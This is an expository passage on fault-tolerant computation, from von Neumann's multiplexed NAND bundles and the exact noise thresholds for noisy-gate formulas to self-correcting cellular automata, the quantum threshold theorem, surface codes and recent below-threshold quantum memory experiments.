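The output bundle is cleaner than either input. It can go straight into the next executive organ, and the circuit can continue like this to any depth.

### Bundle sizes and their cost

These percentages are averages. In a real bundle the fraction of wrong wires fluctuates, and the operation fails if it exceeds the limit Δ. As the number of wires *N* grows, the fluctuations shrink in proportion to 1/√*N*, while the average stays the same distance from Δ. The probability of failure therefore falls roughly exponentially with *N*.

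Von Neumann found that a Δ of 7% works best for this layout and that the gates must err less than 1.07% of the time. Above that rate, the risk of a malfunction stays above a fixed minimum no matter how large the bundles are. For gates with *e* = 0.5%, he gave figures for the probability that one multiplexed operation fails. Michael Godfrey, who edited the lectures in 2010, recalculated them from the accompanying formula.

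| Wires per bundle | Failure probability, von Neumann | Failure probability, recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.7% | 3.0% |
| 2,000 | 0.26% | 0.31% |
| 3,000 | 0.025% | 0.037% |
| 5,000 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10,000 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 20,000 | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 9.2 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| 25,000 | 1.2 × 10⁻²³ | 5.5 × 10⁻²³ |

The largest discrepancy is less than a factor of five. Changing the formula's constant from 0.062 to 0.063 would reproduce von Neumann's column almost exactly, so he may have rounded the constant for print.

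A bundle of 1,000 wires fails more often than a single gate, which fails 0.5% of the time, partly because the bundle counts as correct only if at least 93% of its wires are right. Beyond that size, every additional 1,200 or so wires make failures ten times rarer. The size of the bundle therefore grows with the logarithm of the reliability required, which is the modest overhead that threshold theorems guarantee. Von Neumann only sketched the statistical analysis. *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023) credits Dobrushin and Ortyukov with making the logarithmic overhead rigorous.

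Von Neumann applied the table to a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each operating once every five microseconds. To run for eight hours between errors, the machine has to perform 1.4 × 10¹³ operations with about one failure, which requires bundles of 14,000 wires. Bundles 25% larger would make it 1,600 times more reliable. Each original gate becomes *N* executive gates and 2*N* restoring gates, so if every tube is a gate, the protected machine needs about 105 million tubes.

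His other example was the human nervous system, which he modelled as 10¹³ components that each operate ten times a second. Limiting serious errors to one in 10,000 years requires bundles of about 23,000 wires, and limiting them to one every six months still requires about 19,000. Nearly all the wires are needed to achieve any high reliability with such gates, and the exact level changes the number very little.

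Von Neumann called these techniques "impractical for present technologies of componentry", but not necessarily unreasonable for the nervous system, whose components are far smaller and more numerous. Shannon also concluded that something like multiplexing was at least a possible basis for the brain's reliability. But von Neumann warned that the brain's organisation probably differs deeply from that of his networks, and that the brain uses far shorter chains of operations than a computer does.

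### Assumptions that von Neumann questioned

Von Neumann knew that his assumption of independent malfunctions was a simplification. Early in the lectures he describes a more realistic model, in which malfunctions depend on each other and on the state of the network, and the chance of a malfunction is at most *e* in any particular state. He then adopts the narrower model for the lectures. Near the end he says that a constant *e* is also unrealistic. A NAND gate may fail more often when both inputs are 1 than when only one is. Its error rate may also change with its history, with time or with its surroundings, and may differ from that of other gates. He did not attempt the calculation under these conditions.

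Multiplexing has particular trouble with failures that depend on a gate's inputs. All *N* copies of a gate should receive the same inputs at the same time, so an input on which that kind of gate often fails raises the risk of failure in every copy at once.

He also admitted that he had sidestepped the question of how to scramble the wires. In a network with feedback, a signal can return to the gate it came from, and an error may then persist. If a multiplexed memory feeds each output wire back to the input with the same number, without scrambling them, the bundle is just *N* separate one-gate memories. With gates that err 0.5% of the time, each memory has only a 68% chance of holding the right value after 100 cycles, and a larger bundle does nothing to stop this decay.

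As a remedy, von Neumann proposed a fixed rearrangement in which the wires are numbered in binary and each wire goes to the position found by moving the last digit of its number to the front. He thought it plausible that this could replace a random permutation, with bundles that grow only logarithmically, but he did not prove it.

### Later checks of small bundles

The normal approximation behind von Neumann's table is accurate only for large bundles, but engineers who hoped to build circuits from tiny, fault-prone devices wanted results for small ones. Norman, Parker and colleagues (2005), in *Evaluating the Reliability of NAND Multiplexing with PRISM*, used PRISM, a program that calculates the exact probability of every outcome of a random process. According to PRISM's *NAND Multiplexing*, they studied bundles of 20, 40 and 60 wires. Even for 20 wires, a direct model of the executive organ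 alone had more than 10¹⁴ states. By tracking only the number of wires that carry 1 and modeling the gates one after another, they reduced a model with one restoring stage to 78,311 states.

The exact model revealed a mistake in an earlier analysis by Han and Jonker, who drew each gate's inputs at random from the bundle. Random drawing can pick one wire twice and miss another, whereas a permutation uses every wire exactly once, so the number of wrong wires stays the same. The difference disappears in an infinitely large bundle but affects results for small ones, and it was greater for 20 wires than for 40.

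PRISM also cites a later result that puts the tolerable error rate for NAND gates at 8.856%, if they fail independently. Von Neumann's 1.07% is therefore specific to his layout and his way of reading a bundle.

Cruikshank and Jacobs went further and showed that neither random wiring nor large bundles are necessary. Random wiring is hard to build because it requires either a new set of fixed connections for every restoring step or a reliable controller that reconnects the gates as the machine runs. It also needs long wires, which add errors. Their design instead arranges the bits in a grid with three positions along each side and applies majority gates along one direction after another. With nine bits in a square, the gates first take the majority within each column and then within each row. A gate that fails spoils a whole column, but this affects only one bit in each row, so the next round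 of majority gates corrects it. The stored value is lost only if at least two gates fail in the same step, which happens with a probability of at most about 3*e*². The design resembles von Neumann's proposal, but it cycles through the digits of a base-three number instead of a binary one.

The grid's reliability rises quickly with its number of dimensions. With 81 bits and majority gates that fail 1% of the time, Cruikshank and Jacobs calculate a failure probability of 3 × 10⁻¹¹ per restoring step. Von Neumann needed more than 10,000 wires to reach that level, with gates that failed half as often. But the two figures measure different things. His covers a complete NAND operation, and he counts a failure as soon as more than 7% of the wires are wrong. Theirs covers only preserving a stored bit, and they count a failure only when further restoring steps, even perfect ones, would settle on the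 wrong value.

The 81-bit grid helps only when the majority gates err less than about 15% of the time, close to the ideal limit of 1/6. For a circuit that also computes, the limit falls to about 12.7%. Cruikshank and Jacobs calculated these results for particular grid sizes and left a proof for larger grids to future work. They could simulate von Neumann's random wiring at 81 bits only for fairly high error rates, where it performed about as well as their own.

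## Exact noise thresholds, the cost of redundancy, and reliable memory

Von Neumann's limits of 0.73% and 1.07% apply only to his particular layouts, and his limit of 1/6 applies only to repeated voting with three-input majority gates. A better circuit design might tolerate noisier gates. Later mathematicians found the exact threshold for one class of circuits, proved lower bounds on the redundancy some computations need, and designed memories and computers that continually correct their own errors as they run.

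### Exact thresholds for formulas

In a formula, each gate sends its output to exactly one other gate, whereas a gate in a general circuit can feed many. The gates in a formula therefore form a tree with a single final output. If two parts of the calculation need the same intermediate result, the designer has to build the gates for it twice. This can make a formula much larger than a general circuit, but its errors are easier to calculate because a gate's inputs never depend on the same earlier gate.

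In these theorems, computation is reliable if some fixed error probability below ½ is achievable for every function, however many inputs it has. That probability cannot be less than *e*, because the answer comes out on a single wire, which is wrong with probability at least *e*. A user who can count the results without error can reduce the error probability further by running the whole formula many times and taking the majority answer.

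Hajek and Weller (1991) proved in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas* that the threshold for formulas of three-input gates is exactly 1/6 (about 16.67%). Von Neumann's method, with more rounds of voting between computing gates, reaches only 9.47%. Hajek and Weller reached 1/6 with a computing gate that reads one copy of its first signal and two separate copies of its second, which gives some protection even during the computation.

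Evans and Schulman (2003), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation*, extended the result to gates with any odd number *k* of inputs:

*e*\* = ½ − 2ᵏ⁻² / (*k* × C(*k* − 1, (*k* − 1)/2))

For *k* = 3 the fraction is 2/(3 × 2) = 1/3, so the threshold is 1/6. For *k* = 5 it is 8/(5 × 6) = 4/15, so the threshold is 7/30, or 23.3%. The calculation behind von Neumann's 1/6 also gives 7/30 when applied to *k* = 5. An error-free majority of five multiplies a small distance from ½ by 1.875, compared with 1.5 for a majority of three, and 1.875 × (1 − 2*e*) exceeds 1 only if *e* is below 7/30.

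Gates with an even number of inputs needed a different approach, because an even number of votes can tie. Evans and Pippenger (1998), in *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas*, a later paper with the same title as Hajek and Weller's, found the threshold for two-input NAND gates. If each input carries 1 with probability *x*, the output carries 1 with probability (1 − *e*) − (1 − 2*e*)*x*². Two layers of such gates have a separate stable level for each bit value only if

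(1 − *e*)(1 − 2*e*) > ¾

This holds for *e* below (3 − √7)/4, or about 8.856%. In *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates*, Unger (2007) proved that no mixture of the sixteen possible two-input gates has a higher threshold.

*Strong Data-Processing Inequalities and their Applications to Reliable Computation* (2024) describes the exact threshold for general circuits as an open question. The best known upper limit is ½ − 1/(2√*k*), from earlier work by Evans and Schulman. Every formula is also a circuit, so the threshold for circuits lies between the two columns below.

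| Inputs per gate | Exact threshold for formulas | Upper limit for circuits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.9% | 14.6% |
| 3 | 16.7% | 21.1% |
| 5 | 23.3% | 27.6% |
| 7 | 27.1% | 31.1% |

Unger conjectures that the two-input threshold is the same for circuits.

### Why signals die out above the threshold

The impossibility proofs reduce computing a function to remembering one bit. They fix all of the function's inputs except one, in such a way that the output still depends on the remaining input. The signal on a wire is the difference between the probability that the wire carries 1 when this input is 1 and the probability that it carries 1 when this input is 0. The signal starts at 1, and some of it has to reach the output.

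A gate with error rate *e* is equivalent to one that outputs a random bit with probability 2*e* and otherwise works perfectly. Above von Neumann's limit of 1/6, a majority gate loses more signal to these random outputs than it can restore by combining three inputs. Hajek and Weller proved that no other three-input gate preserves a bit better over many layers above this limit.

A formula for a function with many inputs needs many layers of gates. If the gates take three inputs each and the function has more than 19,683 (3⁹) inputs, at least one input has to pass through ten or more gates. If the gates err 20% of the time, the answer is wrong at least 42% of the time for some setting of the inputs. As the number of inputs grows, this figure approaches 50%.

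With two-input gates, the signal can briefly grow even when the noise is above the threshold. In Unger's example, an OR gate with 10% noise, whose inputs are both usually 0, raises the signal from 0.1 to 0.128. But its output is 0 less often than its inputs were, which makes the next gates less effective, and two more layers of the same gates reduce the signal to about 0.08. Unger's proof weights the signal by how useful the wire's average value is to later gates, and shows that this weighted signal shrinks.

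### Gates that err less than expected

The exact thresholds assume that every gate errs at the same known rate, a condition Hajek and Weller call "reliably unreliable". Near the threshold, the designs rely on errors cancelling each other in predictable proportions, so a gate that errs less than expected can make the final answer worse.

Unger (2010), in *Better gates can make fault-tolerant computation impossible*, proved that making some gates more reliable can cause the whole design to fail. At some error rate below 8.856%, formulas built from two-input gates work if every gate has exactly that rate, but fail for almost all functions if an adversary can make some of the gates perfect. Unger did not determine the lowest such rate. A manufacturer can avoid the problem by testing the gates and using only those with similar error rates. For three-input gates whose error rate is only guaranteed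 not to exceed a given value, Hajek and Weller place the threshold between 8.415% and 1/6. An upper limit is a weaker guarantee than an exact rate, but it is more relevant to language-model agents because their error rates vary from step to step.

Making one kind of gate nearly perfect doesn't remove the limit either. *Tight Limits on Nonlocality from Nontrivial Communication Complexity* (2018) considers formulas built from AND gates and XOR gates (an XOR gate outputs 1 if its two inputs differ). If the AND gates err between 1/6 and 5/6 of the time, such formulas can reliably compute only functions of a limited number of inputs, however rarely the XOR gates err.

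Other theorems cover signals with more than two values. *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* considers signals with *q* possible values, where *q* is a prime number. It proves that gates with up to three inputs can compute reliably if *e* is below (*q* − 1)/(*q*(*q* + 1)). This limit is 1/6 (16.7%) for two or three values, 13.3% for five and 10.7% for seven. It falls because three nearly random signals seldom agree when there are many values, so a vote corrects less of the noise. The theorem does not show that noisier gates must fail.

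### Where the logarithm comes from

Von Neumann's multiplexing replaces *N* perfect gates with roughly *N* log *N* noisy ones, because the replacement for each perfect gate must fail with probability below about 1/*N*. Gacs (1989), in *Self-Correcting Two-Dimensional Arrays*, reaches the same logarithmic factor by considering groups of faults. In a computation of size *N*, groups of about log *N* faults will occur somewhere by chance, so each crucial piece of information must be spread over at least about log *N* cells.

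Dobrushin and Ortyukov proved that this logarithmic factor is enough for every function. They also claimed in 1977 that some functions need it, using the example of parity, which is 1 if an odd number of the inputs are 1. In *On a Lower Bound for the Redundancy of Reliable Networks* (1991), Pippenger, Stamoulis and Tsitsiklis found two questionable arguments in the proof of that claim and replaced them. The repaired argument has four steps.

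1. Treat part of each gate's noise as noise on its input wires. A gate with error rate *e* behaves exactly like a somewhat better gate whose input wires each flip their bit with a small probability *d*.
2. Suppose that input *i* enters the circuit on *m* wires. All of them flip with probability *d*ᵐ, and then even a perfect computer behind the wires would misread the input.
3. The parity comes out wrong whenever the circuit misreads an odd number of inputs. If it misreads input *i* with probability *qᵢ*, then 1 − 2P(wrong) = (1 − 2*q*₁)(1 − 2*q*₂)…(1 − 2*qₙ*).
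4. To keep P(wrong) below a fixed level under ½, the sum of all the *qᵢ* has to stay below a constant. On average, each must therefore be below a constant divided by *n*, which requires *m* to grow as log *n*.

For example, if each wire flips its bit 1% of the time and the computed parity may be wrong up to 5% of the time, a circuit with a million inputs needs an average of at least 3.6 wires per input. One with a billion inputs needs at least 5.1. A circuit of perfect XOR gates needs only *n* − 1 of them to compute the parity, so noise makes the logarithmic factor unavoidable.

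Gacs and Gal later extended the lower bound to other functions, showing that any function with sensitivity *s* needs at least about *s* log *s* noisy gates. Sensitivity is the largest number of inputs that can each change the answer on their own. An AND of *n* inputs has sensitivity *n*, because when all the inputs are 1, changing any one of them changes the answer.

Pippenger (1985), in *On Networks of Noisy Gates*, proved that "almost all" functions need only a constant factor more noisy gates than perfect ones. This is compatible with the lower bound, because most functions of *n* inputs need far more than *n* log *n* gates even without noise. Pippenger (1989), in *Invariance of Complexity Measures for Networks with Unreliable Gates*, showed for one model of failure that changing the set of gates or the tolerable error rate alters the size of the circuit by at most a constant factor.

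Correction also takes time. For gates that err once in a thousand operations, Hajek and Weller calculate that about 31% of the layers in a circuit built by von Neumann's method are for correction, while the best lower bound they knew was 0.2%. The delay grows without limit as *e* approaches the threshold of 8.856%. Evans and Pippenger estimate that the number of correction layers per computing gate grows slightly faster than 1/(8.856% − *e*).

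### Memories that refresh themselves

A circuit that computes once and stops does not have to preserve its data for long. In a machine that keeps running, every stored bit decays, even if the current calculation doesn't use it. Gacs (1986), in *Reliable Computation with Cellular Automata*, concludes that such a machine must continually restore all its data, and so needs a great many parts working in parallel.

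The simplest way to protect *K* bits is to store many copies of each and repeatedly take votes among them, but the number of copies of each bit has to grow with *K*. Taylor's *Reliable Information Storage in Memories Designed from Unreliable Components* (1968) describes a method that needs less redundancy. It uses low-density parity-check codes, which add extra bits so that many small groups of bits each contain an even number of 1s. If several groups contain an odd number, this indicates an error in the bit they share, which a few gates can then correct. According to Gacs, Taylor's memory uses a number of noisy parts proportional to *K* and holds the *K* bits for a time that grows as a power of *K*.

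Kuznetsov, using an idea of Pinsker's, improved this to a time that grows exponentially with the size of the memory. No design can achieve faster than exponential growth, because all *n* noisy registers in a memory will change at once by chance after a time at most exponential in *n*.

### Toom's rule and self-correcting automata

Like von Neumann's circuits, these memories need long and intricate wiring. A cellular automaton avoids this because it is a regular array of identical cells, and each cell updates its state every cycle based on its own state and those of its nearest neighbours.

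Local voting doesn't store a bit reliably in a single row of cells. Suppose every cell should hold 0 and, in each cycle, takes the majority value of itself and its two neighbours. An isolated 1 disappears in the next cycle, but two adjacent 1s remain because each has a majority of 1s. With an error rate *p*, such pairs appear at a rate of about *p*², and Gacs expects them to erase the stored bit after about 1/*p*² cycles, however long the row is.

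On a flat grid, Andrei Toom solved the problem with an asymmetric vote, in which each cell takes the majority value among itself, its northern neighbour and its eastern neighbour. In a two-by-two block of wrong cells, the north-eastern cell corrects itself in the first cycle because its northern and eastern neighbours are correct. The two cells beside it follow in the second cycle, and the last cell in the third. If each cell instead voted with all four neighbours, three of the five votes for each cell in the block would be wrong, and the block would never disappear. Toom proved that his rule can preserve a bit indefinitely on an infinite grid if errors are rare enough.

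The proof requires cells with a much lower error rate than seems necessary in practice. Gacs reports experiments by Charles Bennett in which the grid retained its bit at error rates up to about 5%, whereas the best proof at the time required an error rate of one in ten million.

Toom's rule also gives a simple way to build a reliable computer, by replacing each cell of any one-dimensional automaton with a flat sheet of copies. In each cycle, the copies first vote within their sheet by Toom's rule and then carry out the original computation across the sheets. The sides of the sheets grow only slightly faster than the logarithm of the computation's size, and the computer runs as fast as the original. But the computer is three-dimensional, and cells deep inside a solid block could not get rid of the heat that every correction produces. All the cells in a sheet must also operate in step.

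In 1986, Gacs constructed a one-dimensional automaton that stores information and performs arbitrary computations despite a constant error rate. This disproved many researchers' belief that a one-dimensional automaton must eventually lose all its stored information if every kind of error is possible. The automaton's cells form blocks, and each block simulates one cell of the same automaton, but with a lower error rate. These simulated cells form larger blocks that simulate cells with even lower error rates, and so on. The number of levels grows only as the logarithm of the logarithm of the computation's size, and the extra space and time each grow as a power of the logarithm of that size.

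This is difficult because the cells have no built-in roles. Their division into blocks exists only in their states, which errors can corrupt, so the automaton has to repair that division as well as the data. Gacs's 1989 design uses a two-dimensional grid, where Toom's rule can do part of this repair. The design needs only a constant factor more space than the computation it protects.

### Which faults the theorems tolerate

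Some of these results allow for worse faults than independent random errors. Unger notes that circuits can tolerate a constant error rate even if an adversary sets each gate's error rate according to the gate's inputs, although the threshold is almost certainly much lower. For example, the adversary can stop a gate from erring when its error would have cancelled an earlier one.

*Formulas Resilient to Short-Circuit Errors* considers errors placed by an adversary instead of at random. A short-circuit error replaces a gate's output with one of its inputs. A balanced formula with *d* layers has an equivalent with 4*d* + 10*f* layers that always gives the right answer if at most *f* AND gates and *f* OR gates fail on any path from input to output. Protecting a 20-layer formula against two failures of each kind per path takes 100 layers.

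Gacs's automata can recover from any change to a cell's state if the cell follows its rule again in the next cycle. Gacs considered permanent failures more important in practice, but researchers had not studied them as generally. A language model that always misreads the same instruction is more like a permanently faulty part than a cell with a temporary error.

His 1986 theorem allows some dependence between errors. For any chosen set of *m* errors, each at a particular cell and time, the probability that all of them happen must be at most *p*ᵐ. A common cause easily breaks this condition. If *p* is one in a thousand, the probability that ten particular cells all fail in the same cycle must be at most 10⁻³⁰. A power surge that makes all ten fail once in a billion cycles would exceed this limit by a factor of 10²¹.

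## The quantum threshold theorem and experiments below threshold

Von Neumann's bundles and Toom's sheets protect a bit by storing many copies of it. A quantum computer can't protect its data this way, because nobody can copy an unknown quantum state, and measuring it usually changes it. In the 1990s theorists nevertheless proved a threshold theorem for quantum computers. Since 2024 several groups have built quantum memories that make fewer errors as they grow, which is what the theorem predicts when the hardware's error rate is below the threshold.

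### Finding errors without reading the data

A qubit is a physical system with two basic states, written |0⟩ and |1⟩, such as two energy levels of an atom. Unlike an ordinary bit, it can also be in a combination *a*|0⟩ + *b*|1⟩. A measurement gives 0 with probability |*a*|² and 1 with probability |*b*|². Afterward the qubit is in the basic state that matches the result, so the values of *a* and *b* are lost.

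A bit flip swaps the two basic states and produces *a*|1⟩ + *b*|0⟩. A phase flip reverses the sign of the |1⟩ term and produces *a*|0⟩ − *b*|1⟩, an error that ordinary bits cannot have. Every other error on a single qubit is a combination of these flips. The checks described below turn such a combination into a definite flip or no flip, so a code that corrects both kinds can correct any error on one qubit.

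Majority voting over copies fails because measuring the copies can destroy the data and because the copies cannot be made at all, as SciTechDaily's *Physicists Perform “Quantum Surgery” To Fix Errors While Computing* (2026) explains. Quantum operations act separately on each part of a combination, so a machine that turned |0⟩ into |00⟩ and |1⟩ into |11⟩ would turn *a*|0⟩ + *b*|1⟩ into *a*|00⟩ + *b*|11⟩. This lacks the |01⟩ and |10⟩ terms that two true copies would contain.

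The failed copy is still useful because its two qubits are entangled. Neither has a definite state of its own, and only the pair holds *a* and *b*. With a third qubit, the state becomes *a*|000⟩ + *b*|111⟩. If the second qubit flips, the state changes to *a*|010⟩ + *b*|101⟩. In both terms, the first two qubits now differ, and so do the last two. A device can measure the parity of two qubits, which is whether they agree, without measuring either one. The result reveals nothing about *a* or *b*, so the measurement leaves the superposition intact. Physicists call the set of parity results the syndrome.

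| First and second qubit | Second and third qubit | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| agree | agree | none |
| differ | agree | flip the first |
| differ | differ | flip the second |
| agree | differ | flip the third |

This code misses phase flips. Peter Shor's nine-qubit code catches them by using three such blocks and comparing the signs between them. Watrous (2025), in *Understanding Quantum Information and Computation*, notes that Shor's code increases the chance of an error if each qubit errs more than about 3.23% of the time, because two or more errors among nine qubits are then more likely than one error on a single unencoded qubit.

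### The theorem and its proof by concatenation

The 3.23% figure assumes perfect error correction, but in a real quantum computer, the gates and measurements that correct errors also introduce them. The quantum threshold theorem shows that reliable computation is still possible in principle. It has the same general form as the theorems for ordinary circuits. If the component error rate *p* is below a fixed threshold, noisy hardware can run a circuit of *N* gates with high accuracy, using about *N*(log *N*)ᶜ components.

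In the late 1990s, Dorit Aharonov and Michael Ben-Or proved a version of the theorem, as did Alexei Kitaev and the team of Emanuel Knill, Raymond Laflamme and Wojciech Zurek. Shor had already shown how to compute fault-tolerantly, but his method needed an error rate that shrank as the computation grew. Aharonov and Ben-Or call that requirement "physically unreasonable" in *Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation With Constant Error Rate*. An earlier version of the paper, *Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation With Constant Error*, put the constant threshold at about one in a million.

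The usual proof starts with a code that can correct any single error in a block of qubits, such as Andrew Steane's seven-qubit code. The block as a whole stores one logical qubit. A small circuit called a gadget replaces each gate of the original circuit. It performs the gate on encoded qubits, and a round of error correction follows. One fault does no lasting harm, so the encoded step fails only if at least two components fail. If *C* pairs of components can cause such a failure, then

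P(encoded step fails) ≤ *Cp*²

Encoding helps if *Cp*² is less than *p*, so *p* has to be below the threshold, 1/*C*. If every pair of components were fatal, a gadget with about 140 components would have a *C* of roughly 10,000 and a threshold of one in 10,000.

The designer can then treat the encoded circuit as an ordinary circuit and encode it again, a procedure known as concatenation. It resembles Moore and Shannon's repeated replacement of relays with networks of relays. Each level squares the error rate and multiplies it by *C*, so after *k* levels the bound is

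*pₖ* = (1/*C*) × (*Cp*)^(2ᵏ)

The table uses *C* = 10,000 and leaves out the extra qubits needed for measuring syndromes.

| Levels of encoding | Qubits per logical qubit | Error if *p* is 1 in 100,000 | Error if *p* is 1 in 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.02% |
| 1 | 7 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.04% |
| 2 | 49 | 10⁻⁸ | 0.16% |
| 3 | 343 | 10⁻¹² | 2.6% |

When *p* is one in 100,000, a tenth of the threshold, each level squares that ratio, so the error rate falls to a hundredth of the threshold after one level and a ten-thousandth after two. When *p* is one in 5,000, twice the threshold, each level adds more errors than it removes.

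The logarithmic overhead follows from the same formula. For a tolerated failure probability δ, the limit for each step is again δ/*N*, which requires

2ᵏ ≥ log(*N*/(*C*δ)) / log(1/(*Cp*))

If a gadget has *G* components, *k* levels multiply the size of the circuit by *G*ᵏ, which equals 2ᵏ raised to the power log₂ *G*. The overhead is therefore a power of log *N*. For gadgets with 140 components, the exponent is about 7, so "modest" describes how the overhead grows with the length of the computation, not how large it is. Watrous calls the Steane code's threshold minuscule and probably out of reach in practice.

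This derivation does not account for correlated errors. Even if the physical errors are independent, the errors that remain after one level of encoding may not be, so the noise at the second level can differ in kind from the noise at the first. Rigorous proofs therefore use a noise model that allows some correlation. They also assume that the ordinary computer that interprets the syndromes makes no mistakes, much as Moore and Shannon assumed perfect wiring.

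### Gates that keep errors apart

The bound *Cp*² holds only if one fault cannot cause two errors in the same block. Even a gate that works perfectly can spread an error from one qubit to another. A controlled-NOT gate flips its target qubit if its control qubit is 1, so a bit-flip error on the control spreads to the target. Phase-flip errors spread from the target to the control.

If both qubits belong to the same block, a single fault leaves two errors, which the Steane code cannot correct. The failure probability of an encoded step would then be proportional to *p* instead of *p*², and adding levels of encoding could not bring it towards zero.

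The simplest solution is a transversal gate, which connects each qubit in one block only to the corresponding qubit in the other. A single error can still spread between blocks, but it leaves at most one error in each, which the block can correct. However, the Eastin–Knill theorem shows that no code able to detect even a single error can perform a complete set of quantum gates this way.

Designers can supply the missing gates with magic states, specially prepared encoded qubits that a circuit of easier gates can consume to perform a harder one. The machine prepares them away from the data and discards any that fail a test, so preparation errors do not spread to the computation.

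Syndrome measurements need similar care, because they too use gates that connect qubits. Shor's method gives each data qubit in a parity check its own helper qubit and entangles the helpers with one another. The machine repeats the measurement because a single result may be wrong.

### The surface code and its distance

Most experiments on superconducting chips use the surface code, which needs connections only between neighbouring qubits. Its data qubits form a square grid with *d* qubits along each side. The *d*² − 1 measure qubits between them each repeatedly check the parity of the two or four data qubits around them. Half the checks detect bit flips and half detect phase flips. One logical qubit therefore takes 2*d*² − 1 physical qubits.

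A single bit flip changes the results of the two checks next to it. If a chain of neighbouring qubits flips, each check in the middle is next to two flipped qubits, so its result stays the same and only the checks at the ends change. A program called a decoder pairs up the ends and corrects the qubits along a short path between them. This path doesn't have to match the actual chain, because the stored data is unchanged if the errors and corrections together form a closed loop.

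The logical qubit fails if errors and corrections together form an unbroken path from one edge of the grid to the opposite edge. The shortest such path has *d* qubits, where *d* is called the code's distance. *Quantum computing 40 years later* (2021) gives a counting argument for why a threshold exists.

1. A path of length ℓ can start in *d* places and has at most three directions to choose from at each step, so there are at most *d* × 3^ℓ paths.
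2. The decoder chooses the fewest corrections that fit the syndrome, so at least half of the path must consist of real errors. There are at most 2^ℓ ways to choose which qubits those are, and each choice has a probability of at most *p*^(ℓ/2).
3. The probability of failure is therefore at most the sum of *d* × (36*p*)^(ℓ/2) over all lengths from *d* upwards.

If *p* is below 1/36, or about 2.8%, this sum shrinks exponentially as *d* increases. The count includes many paths that rarely matter, so the true threshold is higher when only the stored qubits have errors. Watrous puts it at about 10% for the closely related toric code. Faulty gates and parity measurements lower it considerably. *Surface codes* (2012) gives a threshold of 0.57% per operation, and simulations in *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* (2026) put it at 0.7% to 0.8%.

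Because the decoder fails only if there are at least (*d* + 1)/2 errors, the logical error rate per cycle of checks is roughly proportional to (*p*/*p*\*)^((*d*+1)/2), where *p*\* is the threshold. Increasing the distance by two divides the logical error rate by a factor Λ (lambda), approximately *p*\*/*p*. A Λ above 1 means that the machine is below the threshold, but the closer Λ is to 1, the more qubits are needed to reach a given logical error rate. In the 2026 simulations, a component error rate of 0.5% was below the threshold, yet going from distance 3 to distance 17 reduced logical errors only about fifteenfold.

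### Google's below-threshold memory

The first clear demonstration of error correction below threshold with a surface code came from Google's Willow chip. Google Quantum AI and Collaborators (2024), in *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold*, used a 105-qubit superconducting processor to run a distance-7 code with 49 data qubits, 48 measure qubits and four qubits that removed leakage. Leakage occurs when a qubit enters a state other than |0⟩ or |1⟩. *Nature* published the paper in 2025.

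In each run, the researchers stored a known logical state, put it through up to 250 cycles of parity checks, measured the data qubits and compared the decoder's answer with the original. They also ran nine distance-3 codes and four distance-5 codes on parts of the same grid, so differences between individual qubits largely averaged out. The logical error rate fell by a factor of 2.14 ± 0.02 with each increase in distance, reaching 0.143% ± 0.003% per cycle at distance 7. The logical qubit lasted 291 microseconds, 2.4 times as long as the best physical qubit on the chip.

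An error rate of 0.143% per cycle is still high enough that after 250 cycles, which take less than a third of a millisecond, the stored value would be wrong about 26% of the time. Extrapolating from the measured Λ, the paper estimates that an error rate of one in a million would require distance 27 and 1,457 physical qubits. Improving the components would reduce errors far more than adding qubits. Halving the physical error rate would reduce the logical error rate at distance 27 by a factor of about 2¹⁴, or 16,000.

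The team also deliberately raised the physical error rate. The logical error curves for distances 3, 5 and 7 crossed at roughly the same physical error rate, above which the larger codes did worse. This shows the threshold on a single processor. Below the crossing, the logical error rate fell less steeply than the formula predicts; its exponent was about 80% of the expected value. The researchers suspect correlated errors in the chip are the cause.

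A long computation also needs a decoder that keeps up with the machine, or unprocessed syndromes accumulate. On a 72-qubit chip, Google's decoder kept pace with a distance-5 code for a million cycles of 1.1 microseconds each, with a constant average delay of 63 microseconds. Its logical error rate was 0.35%, compared with 0.27% for a slower decoder that processed the data afterwards. Over 15 hours of repeated tests, Λ stayed close to 2.2.

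### Results on other machines

Several other groups have since reported memories that improve with size. A Chinese team ran a distance-7 surface code below threshold on its superconducting Zuchongzhi 3.2 processor, using microwave pulses to suppress leakage (Geo News' *China challenges Google in quantum error correction with Zuchongzhi 3.2 processor* (2025)). Atom Computing showed the same trend over several rounds of correction with a toric code encoded in neutral atoms, according to *Neutral Atom Quantum Computing* (2026).

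The lowest published error rate belongs to Helios, a 98-qubit computer made by Quantinuum, which stores its qubits in electrically charged barium atoms. Helios can move these ions, so any two of them can interact directly. In October, Quantinuum (2026) reported results for a colour code, a relative of the surface code that allows more transversal gates. The code was run at distances 3, 5 and 7, using 7, 19 and 37 physical qubits for the data. Each increase in distance reduced logical errors by a factor of 12. At distance 7, the error rate was 0.0005% per round, or about five in a million.

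Live Science's *'A new record in quantum error correction'* compares this with 0.0772% for Willow. That is about half the rate in Google's 2024 paper, so it presumably comes from later measurements. Error rates per round also don't account for how long a round takes, and Google considers fast operation an advantage of superconducting qubits.

The Vanguard USA's *Quantinuum Helios hits 99.9995% logical memory fidelity* (2026) reports Quantinuum's projection that about 30,000 physical qubits could provide 100 logical qubits with error rates of one in a trillion. The arithmetic is sound if each increase in distance continues to reduce the error rate by a factor of 12. Six more increases, to distance 19, would then bring the error rate to about 1.7 in a trillion, with 271 data qubits for each logical qubit. But the company has measured only two increases, and an error floor reached before distance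 19 would invalidate the projection.

Storing logical qubits is also easier than computing with them, which requires performing gates on the qubits while continuing to correct their errors. On Helios, a simple operation between two logical qubits failed about seven times in 100,000, roughly ten times as often as a round of storage. Steven Flammia of Virginia Tech called the result impressive, but cautioned that error rates may not stay as low in more complex operations.

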